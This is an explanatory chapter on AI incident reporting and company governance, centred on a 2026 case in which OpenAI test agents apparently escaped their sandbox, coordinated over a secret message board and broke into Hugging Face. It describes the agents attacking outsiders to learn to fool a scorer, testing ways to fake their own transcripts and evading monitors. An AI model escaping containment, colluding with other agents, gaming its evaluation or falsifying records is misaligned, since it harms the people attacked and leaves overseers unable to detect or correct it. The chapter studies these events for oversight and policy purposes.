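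## Reporting and investigating incidents

Companies use tests, audits and interpretability tools to find dangers in advance. Incident reporting deals with the dangers they missed. If an agent breaks into somebody else's computers, the victim needs to know quickly, and other developers need to know whether their own agents might do the same. The process has seven steps:

1. The company detects the event, ideally through its own monitoring. Otherwise it may hear from the victim, or never find out.
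2. Staff classify the event. The OECD's *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025), for instance, treats these attacks as a "hazard" rather than an "incident", because they could plausibly cause harm but nobody had reported a specific case.
3. The company notifies those harmed, so that they can protect themselves.
4. It tells the authorities, who may know of similar events elsewhere.
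5. Somebody investigates. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that existing reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out an agent's chain of thought and browser history.
6. The company or the investigators publish what they found.
7. The company corrects the fault, and also its first account if that was wrong.

A company that classifies an event as minor can skip most of the later steps, so a lot depends on who does the classifying.

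### How aviation separates reporting from blame

People who report their own mistakes risk punishment, and aviation had to solve this problem long before AI companies did. In December 1974 a TWA crew descended too early on the approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

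The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a confidential system for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has collected the reports since 1976. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns and sends out warnings. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

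A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It can compel people to hand over evidence and publishes its findings, but it cannot fine anyone. US law keeps its conclusions about the cause of an accident out of lawsuits for damages.

The confidential system works because NASA cannot punish the pilots who report to it, and because pilots can see that their reports lead to warnings. Pilots also have a strong reason to want hazards fixed, since hazards endanger them too.

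AI companies could copy only part of this. There are so few frontier developers that removing a company's name would seldom hide its identity. The people harmed are also often outsiders, so a developer has less to fear from its own mistakes than a pilot does. Confidential reports were also never a substitute for accident investigations, and an AI agent breaking into another company is much closer to an accident than to a near miss.

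### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. Agents running on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The timeline below draws on Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) and ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

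| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 July | The agents plan and carry out the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |
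| 29 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical account |
| By 31 July | OpenAI discloses that the incident affected more outside organisations than it first reported |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff tell a security conference that the agents used a secret message board, and that the activity leading to the attack began in May |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research publish a 91-page one |

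The worst failure was in detection. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion without help, while OpenAI took a week to learn that it was responsible. OpenAI then told the public within a day and later corrected its account. It also acknowledged that "some early signals" could have prompted it to respond sooner.

OpenAI's own report could have been more informative. Forlini notes that it was almost all text and left out the prompt OpenAI had given the agents, whereas Hugging Face published code and evidence from its systems.

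### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. According to Goyal and colleagues, this was the only external investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the researchers' findings and the terms they worked under.

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found ways to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. The agents divided the work, and some gave up their own chances of passing to gather information for the group.

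The investigators also corrected the usual explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the agents did it mainly to learn how to fool an automatic scorer, which they believed would check how they had got their answers. OpenAI had not switched on any such check. It had first said that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, but they already had a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. A company that accepted this first explanation might have concentrated on hiding its answers better, which would not have dealt with the agents' real motive.

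The investigation had narrow terms. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which asked:

- which models took part
- what instructions they had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour

The report's scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and repairs. Nathan Calvin of the think tank Encode AI complained to Mission Local that the report therefore contained little about OpenAI's organisational failures, including what the company knew and when. In Fortune (2026), the policy specialist Peter Wildeford compares these limits to an aircraft manufacturer restricting the scope of a crash investigation.

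OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. METR marked some redactions and reported that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. One marked redaction concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. OpenAI let the investigators publish only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100.

OpenAI gave the investigators more access as the work went on. It had planned a two-day visit and first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set of 1,196. They also questioned nine of its researchers.

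Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. It sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that a plainly malicious act was malicious. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out. A model from another developer might have been safer, though OpenAI would have had to let it read confidential transcripts.

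METR depended on the company's goodwill, as it had in its reviews of Anthropic, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board does not need an invitation from Boeing to investigate an accident. METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage future invitations had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions.

### Why California did not require a report

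California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, obliges frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an event must fit one of four descriptions:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
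- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

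The intrusion injured nobody and caused limited financial damage, so only the fourth description could have applied. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) think the event may have met each part of that description. The exception for tests may not have covered the event, because the test measured hacking ability and was not designed to provoke deception. They are least sure that the event demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe.

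When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. On 10 August an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold". On 26 August METR reported that agents had tested ways to fake parts of their own transcripts. A lawyer could still argue that fooling a test's scorer is not the same as subverting OpenAI's monitoring, but the state had reached its view before the best evidence of deception was public. As Arnold and Llerena argue, a law shouldn't require people to have this sort of information before they file an incident report, because incident reports are supposed to produce it.

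A report might not have helped much anyway, because it need contain only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. California requires reports of the worst events but not of near misses. It exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. This is roughly the reverse of aviation, where reports on the worst accidents are public and near misses are also reported.

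OpenAI now supports stricter rules. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to give prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls. Such a rule would probably have covered the Hugging Face case without proof of deception or a risk of catastrophe.

### The Medicare portal and OpenAI's published cases

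In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal. It accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The Australian government learned of this only in September. Officials were furious about the delay, according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026).

Governments can be slow too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts revealed delays in Canberra. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit which found that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, reported 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator at least 50 days after learning of them. These cases suggest that many kinds of organisations put off reporting their failures, though this does not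 excuse OpenAI.

By the time the Medicare case became public, OpenAI had begun publishing a series of incidents. In early September, Reuters had linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German wiki. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the wiki case similar to examples of misalignment it had already shared, and that the AI community lacked a clear standard for reporting such events.

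Outsiders kept finding more agent activity. Fortune (2026) reported it on 12 further websites. Public statistics from Vanderbilt University showed that agents had requested a single news page tens of thousands of times and, in doing so, had written someone's access key into a publicly readable log.

On 16 September OpenAI published reports of six safety incidents, the first under a new disclosure framework. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing a process for raising safety issues internally. By 16 October it had published 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).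 A reporting deadline that runs from the day of discovery, as California's does, would not have made OpenAI find them sooner.

The series is open but selective. OpenAI published these cases and called its own failures critical, although American transparency laws did not require it to publish them. But it also wrote the framework, decided which events qualified, and started the series only after outsiders had exposed some of its agents' behaviour. A letter to OpenAI in Capitol Releases demands a full list of incidents and quotes an employee who had told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

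### What a count of incidents can mean

Publishing 19 cases does not make OpenAI more dangerous than a company that has published none. KQED warned in July that silence from Meta and others did not prove they had had no similar incidents, and Meta disclosed one within days.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collected 24 incidents from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic accounts for most of them because it had described more incidents in enough detail to include, so its share doesn't measure how often its models cause incidents compared with other companies' models.

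A company can look safer than another despite having more incidents, because the number it publishes also depends on the share it detects and the share of those it publishes. Suppose a careful company has 100 incidents, detects 60% of them and publishes half of those, so it reports 30. A careless company that has 300 incidents, detects 10% and publishes a third of those reports only 10.

A second, independent search can help estimate how many incidents a company has missed. Suppose the company's monitors find 40 incidents, an outside team searching the same records finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The outside team has found 12 of the company's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all incidents, there were about 100, and the company missed about 60. This calculation assumes the two searches are independent. If both searches miss the same well-hidden incidents, the true number is higher.

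No company seems to publish such an estimate, but testing the monitors directly also gives some idea of what they miss. In October, METR reported that two researchers had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. Readers would also need to know how much a company uses its agents, since one that runs a million will probably have more incidents than one that runs a thousand.

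### METR's proposal and the companies' concerns

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for independent investigations. Investigators would establish what the agents did and why, and also whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder describes the access METR thought they would need, which was much more than it got in August:

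| Proposed access | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None; the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

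METR also suggested removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes, which would take much longer. It accepted that a narrower first investigation could get basic facts to the public quickly, and its work at OpenAI fits that description. Nobody has yet published the deeper investigation that should follow.

Companies have legitimate security concerns about such access. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model after the attack, a sensible precaution since it had just helped to hack another company. But this also meant nobody could reproduce the behaviour. OpenAI could perhaps have let the investigators run the model on isolated machines under supervision. Publishing exactly how the agents got in could help other attackers, so investigators should leave out some details, at least until the victims have fixed the weaknesses.

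Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine some reports and send only a short notice at first if a full report would interfere with containing the damage. They also point out that under a voluntary system the companies that disclose the most attract the most scrutiny. California's attorney general, for example, is investigating the hack that OpenAI admitted to.

Liability is harder to deal with because an honest report can become evidence against the company that wrote it. A rule like aviation's could keep investigators' conclusions out of lawsuits while leaving victims free to sue on the underlying facts. But the AI company holds most of those facts, so victims would also need a way to get them.

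## Boards, internal audit and whistleblowers

An AI company's own staff work there all year, while an outside evaluator might spend a few months. Staff see each model before anyone else does and can object before its release.

Large companies, especially banks, often divide this work among three groups. Suppose the invented company is about to release a chatbot that might help someone make a nerve agent. The engineers who build the chatbot also build its filters and are responsible for making them work. A separate risk team tests the filters and can object to the release. An internal auditor then checks both groups, for example by finding out whether the risk team ran the tests it reported and whether the engineers fixed the faults it found. The board of directors can overrule all of them, including the chief executive. The White House Accord follows much the same pattern but adds an outside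 assessor.

An internal auditor who reports to the executive who wants to release a chatbot has to criticise the person who sets her pay, so companies usually have her report to a committee of the board. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal auditor, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta are listed, does not. Big companies tend to have an internal auditor anyway, mainly to check their financial controls. Checking a model takes very different skills.

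### Auditing a system from the inside

The best-known procedure for an internal audit of an AI system comes from Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Most of them worked at Google, and they borrowed ideas from aerospace, medical devices and finance. The audit runs alongside development, so the auditors can still recommend abandoning the product. It has five stages, and each leaves documents that a later reader can check:

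1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the system is for and compare that with the company's stated principles. They write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which describes who could be harmed and how. For the chatbot, they would have to consider people who never use it, such as the victims of an attack.
2. **Mapping.** They work out who built each part and who has a stake in it, and they interview the staff. This produces a map of the people involved and a record of the interviews. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering document that lists the ways each part could fail and what would follow.
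3. **Collecting artifacts.** They draw up a checklist of the documents that should exist, including model cards and datasheets, and gather them. A gap is informative too. If nobody can find the results of the Welsh-language tests, perhaps nobody ran any.
4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail, and then chart the risks by how likely and how severe each failure is.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the principles from the first stage and agree on a plan to fix the faults. They leave a summary report and a design history file, which brings the earlier documents together.

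Internal auditors can do this on an unreleased model, with full access to the data and code and without disputes over trade secrets. But they work for the company, which Raji and colleagues acknowledge could bias them. The procedure also has them assess the model against the company's own principles, however undemanding those are.

A written procedure does not guarantee independence, and it did not protect two of the co-authors. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had earlier proposed datasheets and model cards, led Google's team on ethical AI. Gebru lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company.

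### What a certificate covers

A company can also hire an outside firm to certify how it manages AI against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The certifier looks at records and interviews staff to check whether the company has an AI policy, has made particular people responsible for it, assesses the risks and the effects on people, audits itself, and corrects the problems it finds. The standard's annex lists 38 controls, and the company may leave out any it considers irrelevant if it explains why. A certificate lasts three years, with a smaller check every year.

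The certifier does not test how a model behaves. The standard sets no limit on how often a model may fail and no rule about which models are too dangerous to release. The company also chooses which products and departments the certificate covers, so a buyer should read the scope first.

Certification still helps a hospital choose a supplier, because a company with no process for handling faults will probably handle them badly. But Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025 and a year later dropped its promise to pause, which nothing in the standard prevented. A company can remain certified if it follows a documented process for weakening its commitments.

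### Who can stop a release

Under American company law the board has the final say over management, so in principle any of these boards could stop a release. A board's ability to do so in practice depends on whether the directors hear about the danger in time and on who can remove them if they act.

| Company | Who could stop a release | Who appoints the board | Known use of the power |
|---|---|---|---|
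| Anthropic | Management; the board can overrule it | A trust elects four of seven directors, and the founders control the vote for the other three | None |
| OpenAI | Management, which can override its Safety Advisory Group; a board-level Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | The board fired the chief executive in 2023 and soon took him back |
| Google | Executives; which body could overrule them is unclear | Alphabet's shareholders, with the two founders holding most of the votes | None |
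| Meta | Executives; its safety framework gives the board no role | Shareholders, with Mark Zuckerberg holding most of the votes | None |

"None" in the table means no case is publicly known. A board might have quietly delayed a model, and the company would have little reason to announce it. It is also possible that no board of a leading AI company has ever stopped one.

At Meta, Zuckerberg can replace any director who opposes him, so the board can at most give him advice, which he might ignore. OpenAI's committee looks much stronger on paper because it is the only body in the table whose explicit job includes halting a release on safety grounds.

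In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their clear legal right to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. Within a week he was back, and three directors who had focused on safety were gone (Fortune, 2024). Nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors also wanted Altman back. OpenAI later said that an outside review had attributed the dispute to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. But a board that wanted to stop a popular and profitable model would face the same pressure from employees and investors.

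### What Anthropic's flotation changed

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect the board from this kind of pressure. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the trust, describe a group of experts in AI and ethics who would gradually gain the power to elect most of the directors. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.

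When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the trust kept this power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before the sale, the trust holds a single Class T share, which elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The public bought Class A shares, which together carry the remaining 49.9%.

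The founders therefore win any general vote on which they agree. If most of them can't agree, the share's votes follow the public's, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. Amazon and Google own 28% of Anthropic between them, but Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, notes that their shares carry no general vote. This keeps them from pressing for faster releases at shareholder meetings, but it also leaves outside shareholders no way to punish management for recklessness except by selling their shares.

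The trust is the main internal check on the founders, but there are several reasons to doubt its strength. It can't stop a release itself. It would have to persuade its directors to act, or replace them, and by then the model might already be on sale. Its majority also depends on keeping its seats filled. In early October, before the flotation, one of the trust's four seats was vacant, so it had lost its majority and there were three directors on each side. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the chief executive could break a tie.

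Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Both groups would usually have money at stake. Each founder owned about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83, although the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

The four trustees in October were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair, though a former central banker presumably has experience of refusing powerful people. Existing trustees choose new ones, so outsiders cannot easily improve the selection, and the trust agreement was not public before the flotation.

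The trust has not had to confront the founders in public, and until it does, outsiders can only guess how it would behave.

### What the prospectus had to disclose

The filing made Anthropic disclose things it had never had to put in a system card, including who held the votes, how much the company owed and what it considered the main threats to its business. The final version showed about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing, of which $70.7 billion falls due within a year. These commitments matter for safety because they would make it very expensive for the company to hold back a model. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to speed up AI development, and that it would not slow down alone.

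A prospectus also has better legal backing than a voluntary document. Investors can sue over a material falsehood, so lawyers check every sentence. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares, doesn't vouch for the contents, and every prospectus carries a notice to that effect on its cover page.

But a prospectus exists to protect investors, so stock market disclosure is no substitute for a safety regulator. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", though Mowshowitz complains that it otherwise mentioned the subject only briefly. Such warnings protect the company, because investors would find it hard to sue over a danger it had disclosed. The warnings include no probabilities or test results, and a person who was harmed by a model but owned no shares could not sue over them.

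### When staff speak up

An employee may still know what happened even if the risk team is overruled, the auditor is timid and the board hears nothing. She can report it to her manager, a confidential hotline, the board, a regulator or the press. The further outside the company she goes, the harder it is for the company to hide the problem, but the risk to her usually increases too.

Confidentiality agreements add to the risk. Companies have good reasons for them, such as preventing employees from publishing a model's weights. But until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or disclose the promise, under threat of losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, refused to sign, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. Kokotajlo later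 told Fortune that there had been a "chilling effect" on publishing research about risk, and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was published.

A company can also punish a critic by citing a different offence. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for leaking information. He says the leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers months earlier, and that the company told him he would have got only a warning if he had not sent the board a memo about poor security. OpenAI denied dismissing him for raising concerns. Outsiders could not tell who was right, and they faced a very similar problem two years later.

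### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's side of the investigation.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI also told Forlini that there had been a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no details and did not link the firings to METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

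The employees gave more specific accounts. Korbak said that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, and replied that "talking to METR was my job". The employees' letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, adds that the company was still writing the rules for the investigation while Korbak worked on it. Balesni had been trying to get several companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. He said that senior people knew of this and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. OpenAI told Wang that her case was about an executive's email, which she had been able to read for recruiting purposes. She said that she had asked the IT department to remove her access, then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model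 to the press.

These accounts are more compatible than they seem. Korbak may have told METR things that a strict reading of the rules forbade, while believing in good faith that he was allowed to. OpenAI may have had a sound reason to dismiss all three, and fairness to them might be a reason not to publish it. But OpenAI made a serious accusation without providing evidence that outsiders could examine, while the accused published a detailed reply. Their version is better supported on the public record, although the reply is their own account of events.

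They feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR, but in November OpenAI signed new agreements with METR and other evaluators. The effect on remaining staff is harder to observe, but an employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong will probably tell an evaluator as little as possible. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. This would take OpenAI almost no effort, and it would help even if the company was right about all three.

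Other employees have left by choice. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) describes a surge of public attention to the risks that month. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

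People who resign like this give up a lot, so their resignations are believable evidence of what they think. They are weaker evidence about the company. A regulator could check a claim that a particular model went into use before its safety tests were finished, but it can't test whether a culture is broken.

### What the law protects

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI safety researchers is legal. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and report to directors every quarter.

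However, SB 53's protection depends on who receives the report. The law covers reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators, so it would probably not have protected Korbak's disclosures to METR, even if his account is entirely accurate.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, is broader. The version that Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025 would forbid retaliation against people who report security vulnerabilities in AI or a company's failure to deal with a serious danger to the public. An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double back pay, and a company could not make her sign these rights away. But the bill also protects only reports made to the authorities or within the company, so it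 would do little for an engineer who confides in an outside evaluator working on site.

Anthropic's employees gained another protection when the company went public. Federal law forbids listed companies from retaliating against staff who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders. This might protect an employee who could show that the prospectus concealed a known danger, but it would not protect one who thought, as Coxon did, that the whole enterprise was irresponsible.

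## Why companies disclose less than they could

Whistleblowers matter because companies withhold so much information, even though a well-known economic theory predicts that withholding it will hurt them. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analyzed markets in which sellers can prove how good their products are. Good sellers will provide proof, so buyers will take silence as a bad sign, and every seller except the very worst will then provide proof too.

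AI companies don't behave like this. The average company scored about 41 out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. The theory is still useful because it depends on several conditions, and companies can stay silent when one of them fails.

### How silence unravels

Suppose many companies sell AI models. Each knows its model's safety score, from 0 to 100, and the scores are spread evenly across that range. Buyers value each company at the score they expect it to have. A company can prove its score or say nothing, but it can't lie.

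If no company disclosed its score, buyers would expect 50 from each, so every company above 50 would gain by proving its score. The silent companies would then have scores between 0 and 50, so buyers would expect 25 from them. Now every company above 25 would disclose, the expectation would fall to 12.5, and so on. In general, if companies below some threshold *T* stay silent, buyers expect *T*/2 from them. A company just below the threshold could raise that expectation to nearly *T* by disclosing its score, so it does. The process stops only when *T* is zero.

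In 1983 Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure, *c*, which could be the price of proving the score or the harm from telling competitors. The company at the threshold must now do equally well either way:

*T* − *c* = *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*

If disclosure costs 10, companies below 20 stay silent. At a cost of 30, companies below 60 stay silent, and at 50 or more no company discloses.

Companies as a group gain nothing from paying to disclose. If disclosure costs 10, four-fifths of them disclose, at an average cost of 8 across all companies, but buyers still value the average company at 50. Smith points out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching notes, that a firm in this position would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. Buyers would then be worse off, because they could no longer tell a company worth 90 from one worth 30.

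Silence can also survive when disclosure is free. Ronald Dye, and later Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon, considered companies that may have no evidence to show and can't prove that they have none. Take 200 companies and suppose buyers know that half of them have no evidence. Those 100 are silent and average 50. Of the 100 with evidence, the ones below *T* also stay silent, and they number *T* and average *T*/2. Buyers can't tell the two groups apart, so they expect the average of both, and the company at the threshold is indifferent when

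*T* = (100 × 50 + *T* × *T*/2) / (100 + *T*)

This simplifies to *T*² + 200*T* − 10,000 = 0, which gives *T* ≈ 41. Companies with evidence of a score below 41 stay silent, and outsiders can't tell them apart from companies that have no evidence. About 71% of companies disclose nothing, even though disclosure costs nothing.

### Which assumptions fit AI

Smith recommends the cost model when a company obviously has the information, and Dye's model when outsiders can't tell whether it does. Both situations arise in AI. A developer knows what it trained its model on and how many chips it used, so if it says nothing about them, it must expect disclosure to cost it something. With incidents and dangerous capabilities, outsiders often can't tell whether the company found nothing, never looked, or is hiding what it found.

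A company may therefore prefer not to run a test if it wouldn't want to publish the result. Requiring every company to run the test would help even if publishing remained voluntary. If the share of companies without evidence fell from 50% to 10%, the threshold in the example would fall from 41 to about 24.

Both models assume that companies can prove what they say. Without an outside check, a careful AI company and a careless one can make the same claim about refusals, so the careful one gains little by making it. The models also assume that the audience notices when a company withholds information and judges the company less favorably, but many chatbot users don't.

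Whether a company discloses good news also depends on how it would affect competitors. According to Smith's notes, a firm is glad to publish news that discourages rivals and tends to hide news that encourages them. A high benchmark score impresses customers without showing a rival how to match it, but a description of a new training method might double the rival's progress. AI companies' disclosures fit this pattern. All 16 signers of the White House commitments reported what their models could do, while most companies say very little about how they made them.

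According to Smith's notes, managers publish bad news more often than the theory can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear being sued for disclosing it late. OpenAI, for example, admitted that its new model could evade its monitors.

### Safety warnings that help a rival

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement gave defenders a chance to fix the vulnerabilities, but competitors also learned from it that a model could find them.

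*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models the choice facing a laboratory that has proof its AI system is dangerous and can either publish a warning or keep quiet. A rival that reads the warning may suspect that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. This hurts an advanced laboratory more because it has a lead to lose.

In Ding's worked example, laboratories with the most advanced models publish warnings less often than others because they lose more if a rival responds by speeding up. A warning is worth 4 to the laboratory and costs from 0 to 12 to prepare. The rival speeds up after about 61% of warnings, and when it does, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and any other laboratory loses 1. An advanced laboratory therefore publishes only if the warning costs less than 4 − 0.61 × 3, or about 2.2, which happens 18% of the time. Other laboratories publish if it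 costs less than about 3.4, which happens 28% of the time.

The figure of 61% comes from the rival's calculation. The rival gains from speeding up only if at least 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories. If it always sped up, many of those laboratories would stop sending warnings, their share would fall to 44%, and the rival would no longer gain. So it limits how often it speeds up, which keeps the share at 60%.

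Rewarding companies for warnings can backfire. In Ding's model, raising the value of a warning from 4 to 7 leads more laboratories to publish, but the rival now speeds up after every warning, and an accident becomes more likely than if nobody could publish warnings. Adding a confidential channel to defenders alongside public warnings works better. The rival then speeds up after only 8% of the public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold.

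These numbers are only illustrative, but there is some evidence that real companies react to each other's progress. Ding cites OpenAI's report that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. OpenAI also expanded its programme for giving trusted users access to cybersecurity models soon after Anthropic's April announcement, but Ding acknowledges that public records can't show whether the announcement prompted the expansion.

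### Why each company waits for the others

Outside audits create a similar problem. Suppose two competing companies, A and B, each decide whether to accept demanding audits. In each box, A's payoff comes first:

| | B accepts | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A refuses** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by refusing, whether B accepts (4 rather than 3) or refuses (2 rather than 1). The same is true for B, so both refuse and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both accepted.

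This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a company can sincerely support a law requiring audits while refusing audits until they are required. Critics often call that hypocrisy, and it might be. But a company that only wanted to look good would behave the same way, so support for a law is weak evidence of a company's motives. Its behaviour once a specific bill reaches the legislature would be better evidence.

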